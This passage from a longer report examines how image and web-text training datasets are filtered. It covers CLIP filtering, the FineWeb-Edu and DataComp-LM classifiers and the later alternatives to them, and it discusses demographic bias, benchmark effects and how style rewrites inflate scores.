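Developers can also design the reward so that an image can't make up for ignoring the user's instruction by being beautiful. When Tencent trained WeLM-Image to edit pictures, it made following the instruction a condition of the reward. DanceFlux and the noise-adjusted PixArt-α are research set-ups, so they don't show how often users of commercial generators have this problem. Guo and colleagues worry that users will gradually adjust their taste to what generators give them, but they did not test this.

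## CLIP filtering, which excludes unevenly without any raters

LAION discarded about nine in ten of its candidate images before scoring any for beauty. It used CLIP filtering, which checks only whether an image and its caption seem to match. *Who's in and who's out?*, an audit by Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), found that this kind of filter keeps some groups' images more often than others'. Nobody rated the images, so a small rater pool can't explain the difference. This makes CLIP filtering a useful comparison for filters that learn from ratings.

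### Matching a picture to its caption

The captions are mostly alt text, meant for people who use screen readers. The filter compares the CLIP embeddings of picture and caption by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

sim(i, t) = (i · t) / (|i| × |t|)

Here i is the image's embedding, t is the caption's, and |i| and |t| are their lengths. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Scores are low in practice. Buschek and Thorp found only 22,645 pairs above 0.5 in all of LAION-5B.

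For LAION-5B, the developers kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. According to *LAION-5B*, this cut 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion. The version of the method in *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing image filters, keeps the top 30 percent of the pool. The resulting threshold is 0.281 with a small CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one, so a score means little unless one knows which model computed it.

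People still affected the result by choosing the threshold. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) report in *LAION-400M* that they set the threshold for an earlier dataset at 0.3 after inspecting examples. Buschek and Thorp calculate that raising LAION-5B's thresholds by only 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, or 16 percent of the dataset.

OpenAI's choices about CLIP's training data matter too. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company searched for image-caption pairs that matched about 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI never released those 400 million pairs, so outsiders can't check whose pictures and captions CLIP learned to match well.

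CLIP filtering also favors pictures with their own captions printed on them, which its users didn't want. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) points out that CLIP is very good at reading text inside pictures, so such a picture can score very high even if the words don't describe what else it shows. The paper's remedy is to score a mirror image of the picture, because CLIP reads reversed text much less well.

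LAION's aesthetic predictor scored only pairs that had passed the CLIP filter, so any exclusions from the two steps add up. If CLIP filtering removes one group's pictures more often, that group is already scarcer when aesthetic scoring begins, and an audit of the aesthetic scores alone won't reveal that loss.

### Which pairs pass

Hong and colleagues ran the filter on the small version of DataComp's pool, which has 12.8 million pairs. They used the larger CLIP model and a threshold of 0.243, which kept 3.84 million pairs. The data came with no information about the people in the pictures, so the researchers inferred it in several ways:

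- They searched captions for words about gender, sexuality, race and religion.
- They ran 100,000 images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, and studied the roughly 11,000 with exactly one detected face.
- They ran language-detection software on 100,000 captions.
- They compared websites by country domain, by the location of the server and by type of site.

The table shows some of the resulting pass rates. The figures marked "about" follow from other numbers in the paper.

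| Pairs | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English captions | 48% |
| Captions in other languages | about 20% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| One face, labelled male | about 29% |
| One face, labelled female | about 25% |

Filtering would raise the share of English captions in the sample from 35.5 percent to about 57 percent. Among common languages, Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the highest pass rates after English, and rarer languages in the pool tended to have lower ones. One would expect this pattern because OpenAI trained the model on English captions. Hong and colleagues extend the criticism to LAION's multilingual data, but the evidence there is weaker because LAION used a multilingual version of CLIP for non-English captions.

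Captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed the CLIP filter much less often than captions with other identity terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues had found a similar pattern with C4's banned-word list, but that list was meant to remove offensive pages, and CLIP filtering is not. One possible reason for the lower CLIP pass rate is that sexual orientation is seldom visible in a picture, so a caption that mentions it may be harder to match.

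Western country domains generally had higher pass rates than non-Western ones. The pattern was similar for server locations and for news sites, where American and British outlets had the highest pass rates. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap narrowed and some non-Western regions had high pass rates, so language explains part of the gap but not all of it.

Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above photography sites, which came second. Several online shops also had very high pass rates, as did Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets. Many of these images are products offered for sale, so the filter favours material that is likely to be under copyright.

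A close match between an image and its caption does not show that the image is suitable for training. In a sample sorted by type of website, 4,104 pairs came from sites classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. The filter kept 1,038 of them (25 percent), not far below its overall pass rate.

### How a gender gap widens

Hong and colleagues used images with a single face to measure exclusion amplification, in which a filter makes a rare group even rarer. Rekognition labelled 42.1 percent more of the faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9 percent more afterwards.

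Suppose the raw data has 1,000 images labelled female and 1,421 labelled male, or 42 percent more male. At the pass rates in the table, the filter keeps about 248 of the first group and 406 of the second, or about 64 percent more male. A difference of about 4 percentage points in the pass rate has therefore widened the relative gap by half. Comparing the two groups with each other exaggerates the change, though, since the share of images labelled female falls only from about 41 to 38 percent.

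Rekognition's labels could be wrong, so the researchers also labelled the faces a second way. They compared each face's CLIP embedding with those of 597 people in a research database who had reported their own gender and race, and gave the face the label of its nearest neighbours. With these labels, 25 percent of images labelled female passed the filter (608 of 2,444), compared with 28 percent of those labelled male (847 of 3,070). The gap is smaller than with Rekognition's labels but in the same direction. This agreement is stronger evidence for the labels than for the overall finding, because both methods used the same images.

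The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Among people whom Rekognition judged to be under 20, female faces were both more common and more likely to pass, while at older ages male faces were. The results for race fit exclusion amplification poorly. Images whose nearest neighbours were Black had the highest pass rate, followed by Latino, White and Asian, even though White faces made up two-thirds of the sample. Hong and colleagues conclude that the filter treats data about overrepresented groups as higher quality. This holds for languages and for gender overall, but not for race.

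Captions that mention women also complicate the gender result, since they pass at twice the average rate. This is partly because they are in English, but they also pass more often than English captions in general. A caption with the word "woman" probably describes the person in the picture, while many captions on pictures of women don't. Whether CLIP filtering disadvantages women therefore depends on whether one counts captions that mention women or images that show women's faces.

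### What the audit can't explain

The researchers inferred all these groups. Rekognition offers only two gender labels, and it may make more errors for some groups than others. The nearest-neighbour method labelled race correctly for 91 percent of test faces but for only 65 percent of Latina women. A website's server may be in a different country from its owner. The researchers dropped "black" and "white" from their caption analysis because the words mostly described clothes.

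Some of the more detailed results are also weak. Hong and colleagues list the words whose pass rates differ most when they appear alongside terms for men or for women. "Technology" and "career" have higher pass rates with terms for men, and "queen" and "girl" with terms for women, which the researchers see as evidence of stereotyping. But the list for men also includes "Texas" and "comfortable", and picking the largest gaps from a long list of words will turn up some that are due to chance.

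The researchers caution that different pass rates don't show that changing only a person's identity would change the score. One group's pictures might come from websites with better alt text. They leave testing this to later work.

Captioning habits probably explain a good deal. Customers find stock photos by searching, so agencies have a strong reason to describe each picture accurately. Buschek and Thorp give two other examples from LAION-5B. Merchants on Shopify, an online shop platform, write alt text with search engines in mind, and SlidePlayer, which hosts presentations, seems to fill it in automatically with the words on each slide. Those words also appear in the picture, and CLIP scores such matches highly. Shopify supplied 140 million pairs and SlidePlayer supplied 72 million.

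### Newer filters and how far researchers have checked them

Most attempts by developers to improve on plain CLIP filtering have aimed for better benchmark results. The filter for DataComp's best dataset also required images to resemble those in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and kept 1.4 billion of 12.8 billion pairs.

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP-style model specifically for filtering, using 357 million image-caption pairs whose captions people had verified. They then fine-tuned it on three standard datasets, including ImageNet. A model trained on the 15 percent of DataComp's pool that this filter ranked highest correctly classified 81.4 percent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 79.2 percent for one trained on DataComp's own best dataset. They also found that how well a model recognised images didn't predict how well it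 filtered data, but that adding even a little unfiltered web data to its training set made it a worse filter.

This method brings back human judgment, though people checked captions rather than rating the quality of pictures. The 357 million pairs are not public, so outsiders can't examine those judgments. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) automates filtering further with a scorer that learns which pairs most improve a model's results on chosen tasks, so whoever picks the tasks decides what counts as good data.

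Newer filters have been only partly checked. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on three datasets of 5 billion image-caption pairs each: one filtered by CLIP, one filtered by a newly trained classifier that judged whether pictures and captions matched, and a random sample with English captions. On tests with household objects, landmarks and scenes from many countries, the lowest average error was 49 percent with the random sample, 55 percent with CLIP filtering and 62 percent with the new classifier, so replacing CLIP made the result worse. But the models trained on CLIP-filtered data were less likely than the others to match random pictures with "male" over "female", so a filter can do badly on one kind of bias and well on another.

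*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) covers more models, 131 in total, trained on 26 datasets. Models trained on datasets with sophisticated filters designed to raise performance tended to have stronger social biases. The models also differed in other ways, and more accurate models were often more biased, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. Neither study counts which groups' images a filter keeps, as Hong and colleagues did, though that would be the most direct way to audit the replacements.

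### Why a skewed result doesn't prove that raters caused it

CLIP filtering shows that at least three things besides raters' taste can skew a dataset. The embedding represents some languages and subjects better than others, captions vary with their writers' habits and commercial interests, and the threshold determines how much those differences affect which pairs are kept. Hong and colleagues measured pass rates with 30 percent of pairs kept, but LAION kept only about 12 percent, so the gaps in pass rates could well be different for LAION.

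A filter can exclude unevenly without scoring the data, for example by keeping only English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) compared models trained only on English captions with models trained on captions from around the world, translated into English. The English-only models were 32.5 percentage points more accurate on household objects from the richest homes than on those from the poorest. With the worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points.

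This weakens some of the evidence about LAION's aesthetic predictor, because CLIP filtering shows a similar pattern without any ratings. The predictor's top scores also favoured images with captions mentioning women over those with LGBTQ+ terms. CLIP filtering can't have produced that result directly, because Taylor and colleagues compared only images that had already passed the filter. But the same websites, captioning habits and embeddings could have caused both patterns, so the predictor's scores are poor evidence here of what the Discord volunteers and contest photographers liked.

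## FineWeb-Edu, where a language model does the rating

FineWeb-Edu is the educational subset of FineWeb, a collection from the AI company Hugging Face. Its filter depends entirely on ratings from a language model, Meta's Llama 3, whereas CLIP filtering uses no quality ratings. The filter kept about 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or 9 percent.

### Building the scorer

Penedo and colleagues drew their 460,000 pages at random from a single Common Crawl snapshot from early 2024 and had Llama 3 70B rate each from 0 to 5. They trained a scorer on 410,000 of the ratings and kept 50,000 to test it. The scorer is linear, like LAION's aesthetic predictor, and uses the output of an embedding model that stayed frozen during training. The embedding model takes at most 512 tokens at a time, or around 400 words, so a long page's score depends on its opening unless someone splits the page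 up.

The test treated Llama's ratings as the correct answers, so the scorer's high F1 score shows only that it reproduces those ratings well. The test didn't measure whether a teacher would agree with either model's ratings.

Penedo and colleagues rounded each score to the nearest whole number, so a page needs 2.5 to count as a 3. They trained small models on data filtered at several minimum scores and chose 3, which gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. A minimum of 2 keeps four times as much text as a minimum of 3, or 5.4 trillion tokens according to *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025).

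### What earns a point

The prompt tells Llama to add up points, one for each criterion a page meets. Penedo and colleagues took this format from earlier work and found that it worked better than asking for a single overall rating.

| Point | What earns it | Faults the prompt tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic | Advertising and irrelevant material |
| 2 | Material that bears on education without matching educational standards closely | Superficial coverage, disorganised or incoherent writing |
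| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula, presented coherently, as in a textbook's introduction | Gaps, some extraneous material, ideas too hard for young pupils |
| 4 | Something like a textbook chapter, clear and consistent, perhaps with exercises and solutions | A little irrelevant material |
| 5 | Outstanding material for teaching at primary or grade school, with detailed reasoning in an easy style | None, and no complex content |

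Llama then justifies its total in up to 100 words and states the score.

With the cut-off at 3, the third criterion largely determines which pages are kept. It tests both subject (whether the page introduces things that schools teach) and style (whether it is coherent). A superb short story, a match report or a guide to getting a deposit back from a landlord can fail on subject. The prompt never mentions accuracy, so a tidy page with the wrong dates for a war could earn the same three points as a correct one, unless Llama lowers the score for the error without being told to.

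The second criterion mostly lists faults, so an excellent page doesn't literally meet it. Llama presumably treats the criteria as levels on a scale and picks one. The fourth and fifth criteria penalise difficulty, but a page that is too hard for children can still get three points, which is enough for it to be kept.

### Who is rating

The most direct human influence is the prompt, which a handful of people wrote. The paper has eight authors.

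The prompt left some criteria undefined, such as what counts as coherent or which country's curriculum to use, so the ratings depended on Llama 3's own judgments. Those judgments reflect the people who wrote its training text and the annotators who helped Meta turn it into an assistant. Unlike LAION's 294 Discord volunteers, these people cannot be counted. Penedo and colleagues mention that Meta had used the same technique, a classifier trained on a language model's output, to find educational text for Llama 3. Llama 3's own training data therefore included web pages that an earlier model had helped to choose.

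Using a language model as the rater has the advantage that anyone can read the prompt and rerun it with a different model, whereas the taste of a Discord server's members isn't written down. Cost is a weaker argument than it seems, because 20 people rating one page a minute could have rated the whole sample in about ten weeks.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) comes close to isolating the effect of the rater. The NVIDIA team had two other models, Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-340B, rate the same 460,000 pages for educational value, then fitted scorers to the ratings using the same embedding model. The original classifier labelled 8 percent of a large web sample high quality, the Mixtral version 9 percent and the Nemotron version 14 percent. Models trained on the three selections averaged 59.0, 58.1 and 58.0 percent on ten benchmarks. Changing the rater can therefore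 nearly double how much text passes while changing the average score by only about one point, though Su and colleagues don't state the exact cut-off behind each share.

### Better at school subjects, slightly worse at everyday ones

The main evidence for the filter is that models with 1.71 billion parameters scored higher on MMLU and ARC when trained on FineWeb-Edu than when trained on unfiltered FineWeb. The MMLU score rose from 33 to 37 percent, which increased the lead over guessing (about 25 percent) by half. The FineWeb-Edu model also reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, whereas a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion.

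In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a different web collection and found similar gains, but also some losses. Accuracy fell from 57.5 to 56.0 percent on HellaSwag, from 71.3 to 69.9 on a test of physical common sense and from 49.9 to 47.9 on one about social situations. These small losses are what one would expect from a filter that favors school material.

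The gains may also depend on the size of the model. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb, which has no learned quality filter, on tasks that involve judging whether one statement follows from another. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 5 percentage points higher at 240 million parameters and 4.4 points lower at 1 billion. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the gains on MMLU and ARC came from a larger model than either. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a benefit measured on a very small model will hold for larger ones.

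### The subjects that disappear

Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from before the filter with 50,000 from after it. Pages on education, history, culture and politics were more common after filtering, while pages on business, law, entertainment, travel and real estate were less common.

Wettig and colleagues provide better numbers. They sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, then selected the 30 billion tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored highest. The pass rates below follow from each category's share before and after selection.

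| Kind of text | Share before | Share after | Approximate pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 59% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 58% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 33% |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 25% |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 7% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2% |
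| Encyclopaedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 63% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 54% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 11% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 8% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 5% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2% |

History passed about 30 times as often as fashion. The real FineWeb-Edu kept 9 percent of its pool rather than 15, so its gaps may be wider. The share of academic writing more than tripled even though the prompt specified school-level material, which shows how loosely a prompt controls the result.

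Wettig and colleagues then tested how much of the benchmark gain comes from this shift in subject matter. They trained a model on text with the same mix of topics and formats as the filter's selection, but picked the pages within each category at random. This model got 84 percent of the filter's average gain. On these benchmarks, the filter's benefit therefore comes mostly from favoring some kinds of page over others, and choosing better pages within each kind adds comparatively little.

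The change of subject also changes which words appear together. In FineWeb, words for religions often appear near "dating" and "singles" because the web has many dating sites. In FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues found "man" associated with "king" and "war", and "woman" with "pregnancy", "cancer" and "children", which they regard as expected for pages about history and health. These associations also portray women more narrowly than men.

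FineWeb-Edu's filter may remove some African American English because of the topics of the pages it appears on. Much informal writing in the dialect is probably in comment sections and on pages about music or social life, which the filter mostly removes. Deas and colleagues don't separate the effect of a page's language from the effect of its subject in the figures they report for the dialect.

### A tea review in the style of Wikipedia

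If the scorer measured educational value, rewriting a page in a different style without adding information shouldn't change its score much. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random FineWeb pages. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 rewrite each page like a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10 percent of the original length. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and NVIDIA's two variants.

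| Model that supplied the ratings | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7 percent in the paper's abstract and 6 percent in its main text. Either is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9 percent of FineWeb's text. Even with a minimum score of 4, about 1 percent of pages passed the filter only after the rewrite.

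Rewriting raised the score of one page, a favorable review of a tea with chocolate chips in it, from 0.52 to 2.76. That rounds to 3, so the rewritten review would enter the dataset as educational material. The score of a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a worksheet on binary code, which started at 4.17, hardly changed.

Some of the increase is legitimate, because the prompt rewards coherent writing and tidying up a muddled explanation of photosynthesis does make it more useful for teaching. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also acknowledge that Qwen made mistakes, and they treat their figures as approximate. The rewritten pages are all both machine-written and in Wikipedia style, and without a second rewrite in another style, such as a chatty blog's, it is hard to know which of the two the classifiers reward. In either case, the tea review is still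 not educational.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz compared 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject domains with rewritten versions, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every domain. In books and literature, the 25th-percentile score for rewritten pages was close to the median for the originals. The researchers warn that someone could rewrite propaganda in the same way to get it past the filter and into training data.

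To find out whether the fault lies with the small scorer or with the language model it copies, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave people the original prompt. Three annotators rated each of 100 pages, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1, a slightly newer model than the one used for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers conclude that much of the problem starts with the language model scoring pages too high.

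That conclusion is plausible, but the sample was far from typical. It was drawn from the pages whose scores had changed most after the rewrite, and was spread evenly over Llama's scores. High scores are rare on the web and have the most room to fall, so the average gap for ordinary pages could be much smaller. The annotators were master's students on a language-processing course, and primary school teachers might have scored the pages higher or lower. A uniform gap would also be easy to fix by moving the threshold. A difference in how people ranked the pages would matter more, but an average gap can't show that.

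### How far one prompt has spread

FineWeb-Edu has become a standard part of pretraining data. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian company's model for which FineWeb-Edu made up 52, 48 and 21 percent of the data in the three stages of pretraining. In total, it supplied about 1.1 trillion of the 2.5 trillion tokens, or 45 percent. The team relied on the cleaning and filtering that the datasets' creators had already done, and added its own copyright check. This is a sensible way to save money, and it means that Llama 3's ratings of what belongs in a classroom determined which English web pages the model was trained on.

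Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list SmolLM3 and EuroLLM among the models whose developers used this kind of filter. Other researchers have also adapted the method. Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM had Mixtral rate 600,000 pages with a similar prompt. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a version with GPT-4o as the rater, and *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reuses the five-point scale.

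Licences affect which model can do the rating. Su and colleagues left the original classifier out of their final pipeline because Llama 3 had supplied its ratings and Meta's licence raised difficulties. Website owners also increasingly influence which pages can be collected. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that over 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. So far this hasn't lowered scores. The share of FineWeb that scores 3 or higher has risen from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

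### Combining several classifiers

Su and colleagues mainly object that discarding 90 percent of the web leaves too little text for a long training run, and that a second filter would have kept different pages. They compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with the DataComp-LM one on a single Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated highly, only 10 percent were rated highly by both. Fewer than a quarter of the pages that passed the FineWeb-Edu filter also passed the DataComp-LM one.

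Their own dataset, Nemotron-CC, combines the DataComp-LM classifier with the two educational scorers they trained themselves. Each classifier ranks all the pages and sorts them into 20 equal bins, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three:

score(x) = max(b₁(x), b₂(x), b₃(x))

A page that lands in bins 4, 6 and 19 therefore counts as a 19, whereas an average would put it near the middle. In a comparison of classifiers, taking the highest score raised the share of text rated high-quality to 25 percent, from between 9 and 14 percent for each classifier alone. A model trained on the larger set averaged 59.4 percent on the benchmarks, slightly above the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection. Tripling the amount of text that passed did not lower the average score, which suggests that the original filter had also removed useful text.

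Some excluded writing comes back this way. Fan fiction, LiveJournal diaries and film pages rank high on the DataComp-LM classifier's list of top sites, whereas FineWeb-Edu's list includes dictionaries, encyclopaedias and NASA. But two of the three classifiers in the ensemble score pages for educational value, so a page still has to resemble either teaching material or the DataComp-LM reference set. Su and colleagues measured overlap, quantity and benchmark scores, but didn't check whether writing in particular dialects or by particular groups returned.

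Su and colleagues kept low-scoring pages in the published dataset, but in altered form. A language model rewrote 403 billion tokens of them in the style of Wikipedia, which cut errors and raised the benchmark average from 52.5 to 54.0 percent. Rewriting a rambling blog post this way removes the blogger's voice, though it may preserve the facts. The team's longest training run, of 15 trillion tokens, still used only the medium and higher tiers.

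IBM's GneissWeb filters less strictly than FineWeb-Edu and keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. It also varies some thresholds by subject, because a rule against hard-to-read text would otherwise remove good pages on science, technology, education and medicine, subjects that FineWeb-Edu already favours.

### Balancing topics

Another response is to set the mix of topics separately and use the quality filter only to choose pages within each topic. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on random mixes of topics, and another 512 on mixes of formats, to predict which mixes would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag. They then applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier within each category, effectively giving each kind of page its own threshold. The average over nine tests rose from 54.2 to 56.2 percent, and the HellaSwag score rose from 56.0 to 62.5 percent, well above the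 score with unfiltered data.

The result is much more mixed as a way of restoring what the filter removed. The last column below shows the mix that Wettig and colleagues aimed for.

| Kind of text | Cleaned web | FineWeb-Edu filter | Mix tuned to the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
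| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 25.5% |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Hobbies and social life recover their full share, and sport and entertainment recover part of theirs. Literature and creative writing get a smaller share than under the filter the method was supposed to correct, because the method tunes the proportions to benchmarks. HellaSwag draws on everyday activities, so a mix tuned to it alone has 12.3 percent sport, while a mix tuned to MMLU has 0.1 percent. A developer tuning to either benchmark has little reason to keep poems. Whoever chooses the benchmarks therefore makes some of the decisions that the rater used to make, and Wettig and colleagues stress that "quality" depends on the task.

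*Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) automates the search further. It groups pages into clusters and repeatedly refines the mix. A model of about 1 billion parameters trained on the final mix beat Llama 3.2 by 2 percent on average across reasoning benchmarks. Benchmark scores guide this search too, so it does nothing specific to preserve topics that no benchmark covers.

### Labelling everything and discarding later

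*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) takes the least restrictive approach. It describes a 24-trillion-token collection from the company Essential AI in which every page has labels from 12 categories, covering topic, format, complexity and quality. Developers select the pages they want with a short database query. Datasets selected with simple queries produced results 14.3 percent better than the best specialised web datasets for code, 24.5 percent better for science and engineering, and 8.6 percent better for medicine, but 8 percent worse for mathematics.

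Labeling pages doesn't restore anything by itself, but it makes exclusion a choice that each developer can see and reverse. Someone who wants user reviews or amateur fiction can ask for them without overriding one company's idea of a good page. However, a model with half a billion parameters still assigns all the labels. Its agreement with other annotators is within 3 percent of a much larger Qwen model's, so any blind spots the two models share will affect every query. The labels also describe pages rather than their authors, so a developer could ask for more comment threads but would need another tool to find out whether this had also restored African American English.

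## DataComp-LM, where human judgment of quality did not predict the best filter

FineWeb-Edu's developers wrote their idea of a good page into a prompt. For the DataComp-LM filter, Li and colleagues instead tried several reference sets, trained a model on the pages each one selected, and adopted the set whose model scored highest on benchmarks. They also had people judge pages by hand, and found that a filter's agreement with those people barely predicted how well it worked.

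### A reference set of questions and answers

The filter is a fastText classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words as features. Li and colleagues trained it to tell positive examples from random pages of a web collection already cleaned with rules. They kept the highest-scoring 10 percent of pages, which contain 3.8 trillion tokens.

Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. OpenAI's models wrote some of it. The other half came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues joined each question to its highest-scoring answer, or to the longer one if two tied. They used only answers with a score of at least 5, from threads with at least three comments.

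Upvotes serve as ratings here, as they did for GPT-3's filter, but these voters were judging explanations rather than links. For the OpenHermes half, the closest equivalents to raters are the AI models that wrote the answers and the people who compiled the collection. None of these voters, models or compilers was asked which text should be used to train a language model.

### Choosing by benchmark score

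Li and colleagues compared this reference set with more conventional ones by training models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each. The scores below are on CORE, the paper's average over 22 benchmark tasks, where random guessing scores 0.

| Reference set | Pages kept | CORE score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 |
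| No classifier | All | 38.3 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 10% | 34.7 |

Filtering with any of the three conventional reference sets produced a worse model than using no classifier. The GPT-3 mixture's 0.8-point deficit may be noise, since Li and colleagues say they could not do enough repeat runs to measure the variation. The other two deficits are harder to dismiss as noise. Selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia made the training data worse for these tests, even though most developers would call Wikipedia good writing.

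Adding trusted text directly to the filtered data didn't help either. In a test with smaller models, Li and colleagues replaced a third of the filtered web data with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange questions, and the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same replacement raised the score for C4, a less carefully filtered web collection, from 23.7 to 25.9. Adding only the Wikipedia articles or books that their own classifier scored highest still lowered the result slightly.

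The people who wrote the benchmarks may therefore have the most influence over this filter, though they never rated a web page for it. Their 22 tasks include trivia, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning, and a program can mark the answers. A reference set made of questions and answers has an obvious advantage on such tests. None of the tasks involves writing a story or a letter to a friend, so a filter could discard every good example of either without directly losing points. Li and colleagues describe their focus as language understanding. They report weaker results on code and mathematics, and say the benchmark should cover fairness and other languages in future.

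The developers' judgment still mattered, because benchmark scores could rank only the candidates they thought of trying. Testing candidates also takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments and estimate that the whole project used about 1.2 million H100 GPU hours.

Nait Saada and colleagues went further and used a benchmark itself as the reference set. They trained a classifier to find web pages resembling the questions in ARC-Easy, the easier part of the school science test. The pages it selected led to higher ARC-Easy accuracy than those selected with any other reference set they tried. No set was best on every task, but OpenHermes combined with Explain Like I'm Five did well on most of them. This supports Li and colleagues' choice, but only as a good compromise among a particular group of tests.

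A filter chosen this way may score well because it selects leaked test questions, as the *Gaperon* report suggested for this classifier. Li and colleagues searched their filtered data for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, removed the matches and trained again. Accuracy rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 percent on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 percent on HellaSwag. Leaks that their search could detect therefore don't explain the good results on those two tests, but they did not run the same check on the other tasks.

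Another team, Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM, also found this advantage. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each of several open datasets. Models trained on the DataComp-LM data averaged 61.4 percent on the team's main group of benchmarks, compared with 58.4 percent for FineWeb-Edu and 56.3 percent for FineWeb. The datasets differ in text extraction and duplicate removal as well as filtering, so the gap can't be attributed to the classifier alone.

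### Sixteen people and 499 pages

Li and colleagues tested whether a filter that agrees with people about which training data is good produces a better model. They asked 16 English-speaking AI graduate students and professors to label 499 random pages as good or bad for training a language model. Each page got three labels, and the researchers used the majority label.

The annotators' ratings reflected their instructions as well as their taste. The instructions encouraged them to look through the benchmark tasks and asked whether a page would help with requests such as writing a poem, replying to an email or cooking a dish. They also warned against harmful content, including vulgar language. The examples of good pages were a noodle recipe and a rambling list of the pros and cons of travel guides, and the bad ones were a church prayer line's dial-in details and an advertisement for a radio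 show.

Even with this guidance, any two annotators gave a page the same label only 71 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. All three annotators agreed on 281 of the 499 pages.

Li and colleagues then used ROC-AUC to measure how well each filter's scores matched the majority labels. ROC-AUC is the probability that a filter scores a random page that people called good higher than a random page that they called bad, so 50 percent is no better than chance and 100 percent is perfect.

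| Filter | Agreement with people (ROC-AUC) | CORE score of the resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| AskLLM | About 82% | About 28.5 |
| Several of the better fastText classifiers | About 73% | Above 31 |

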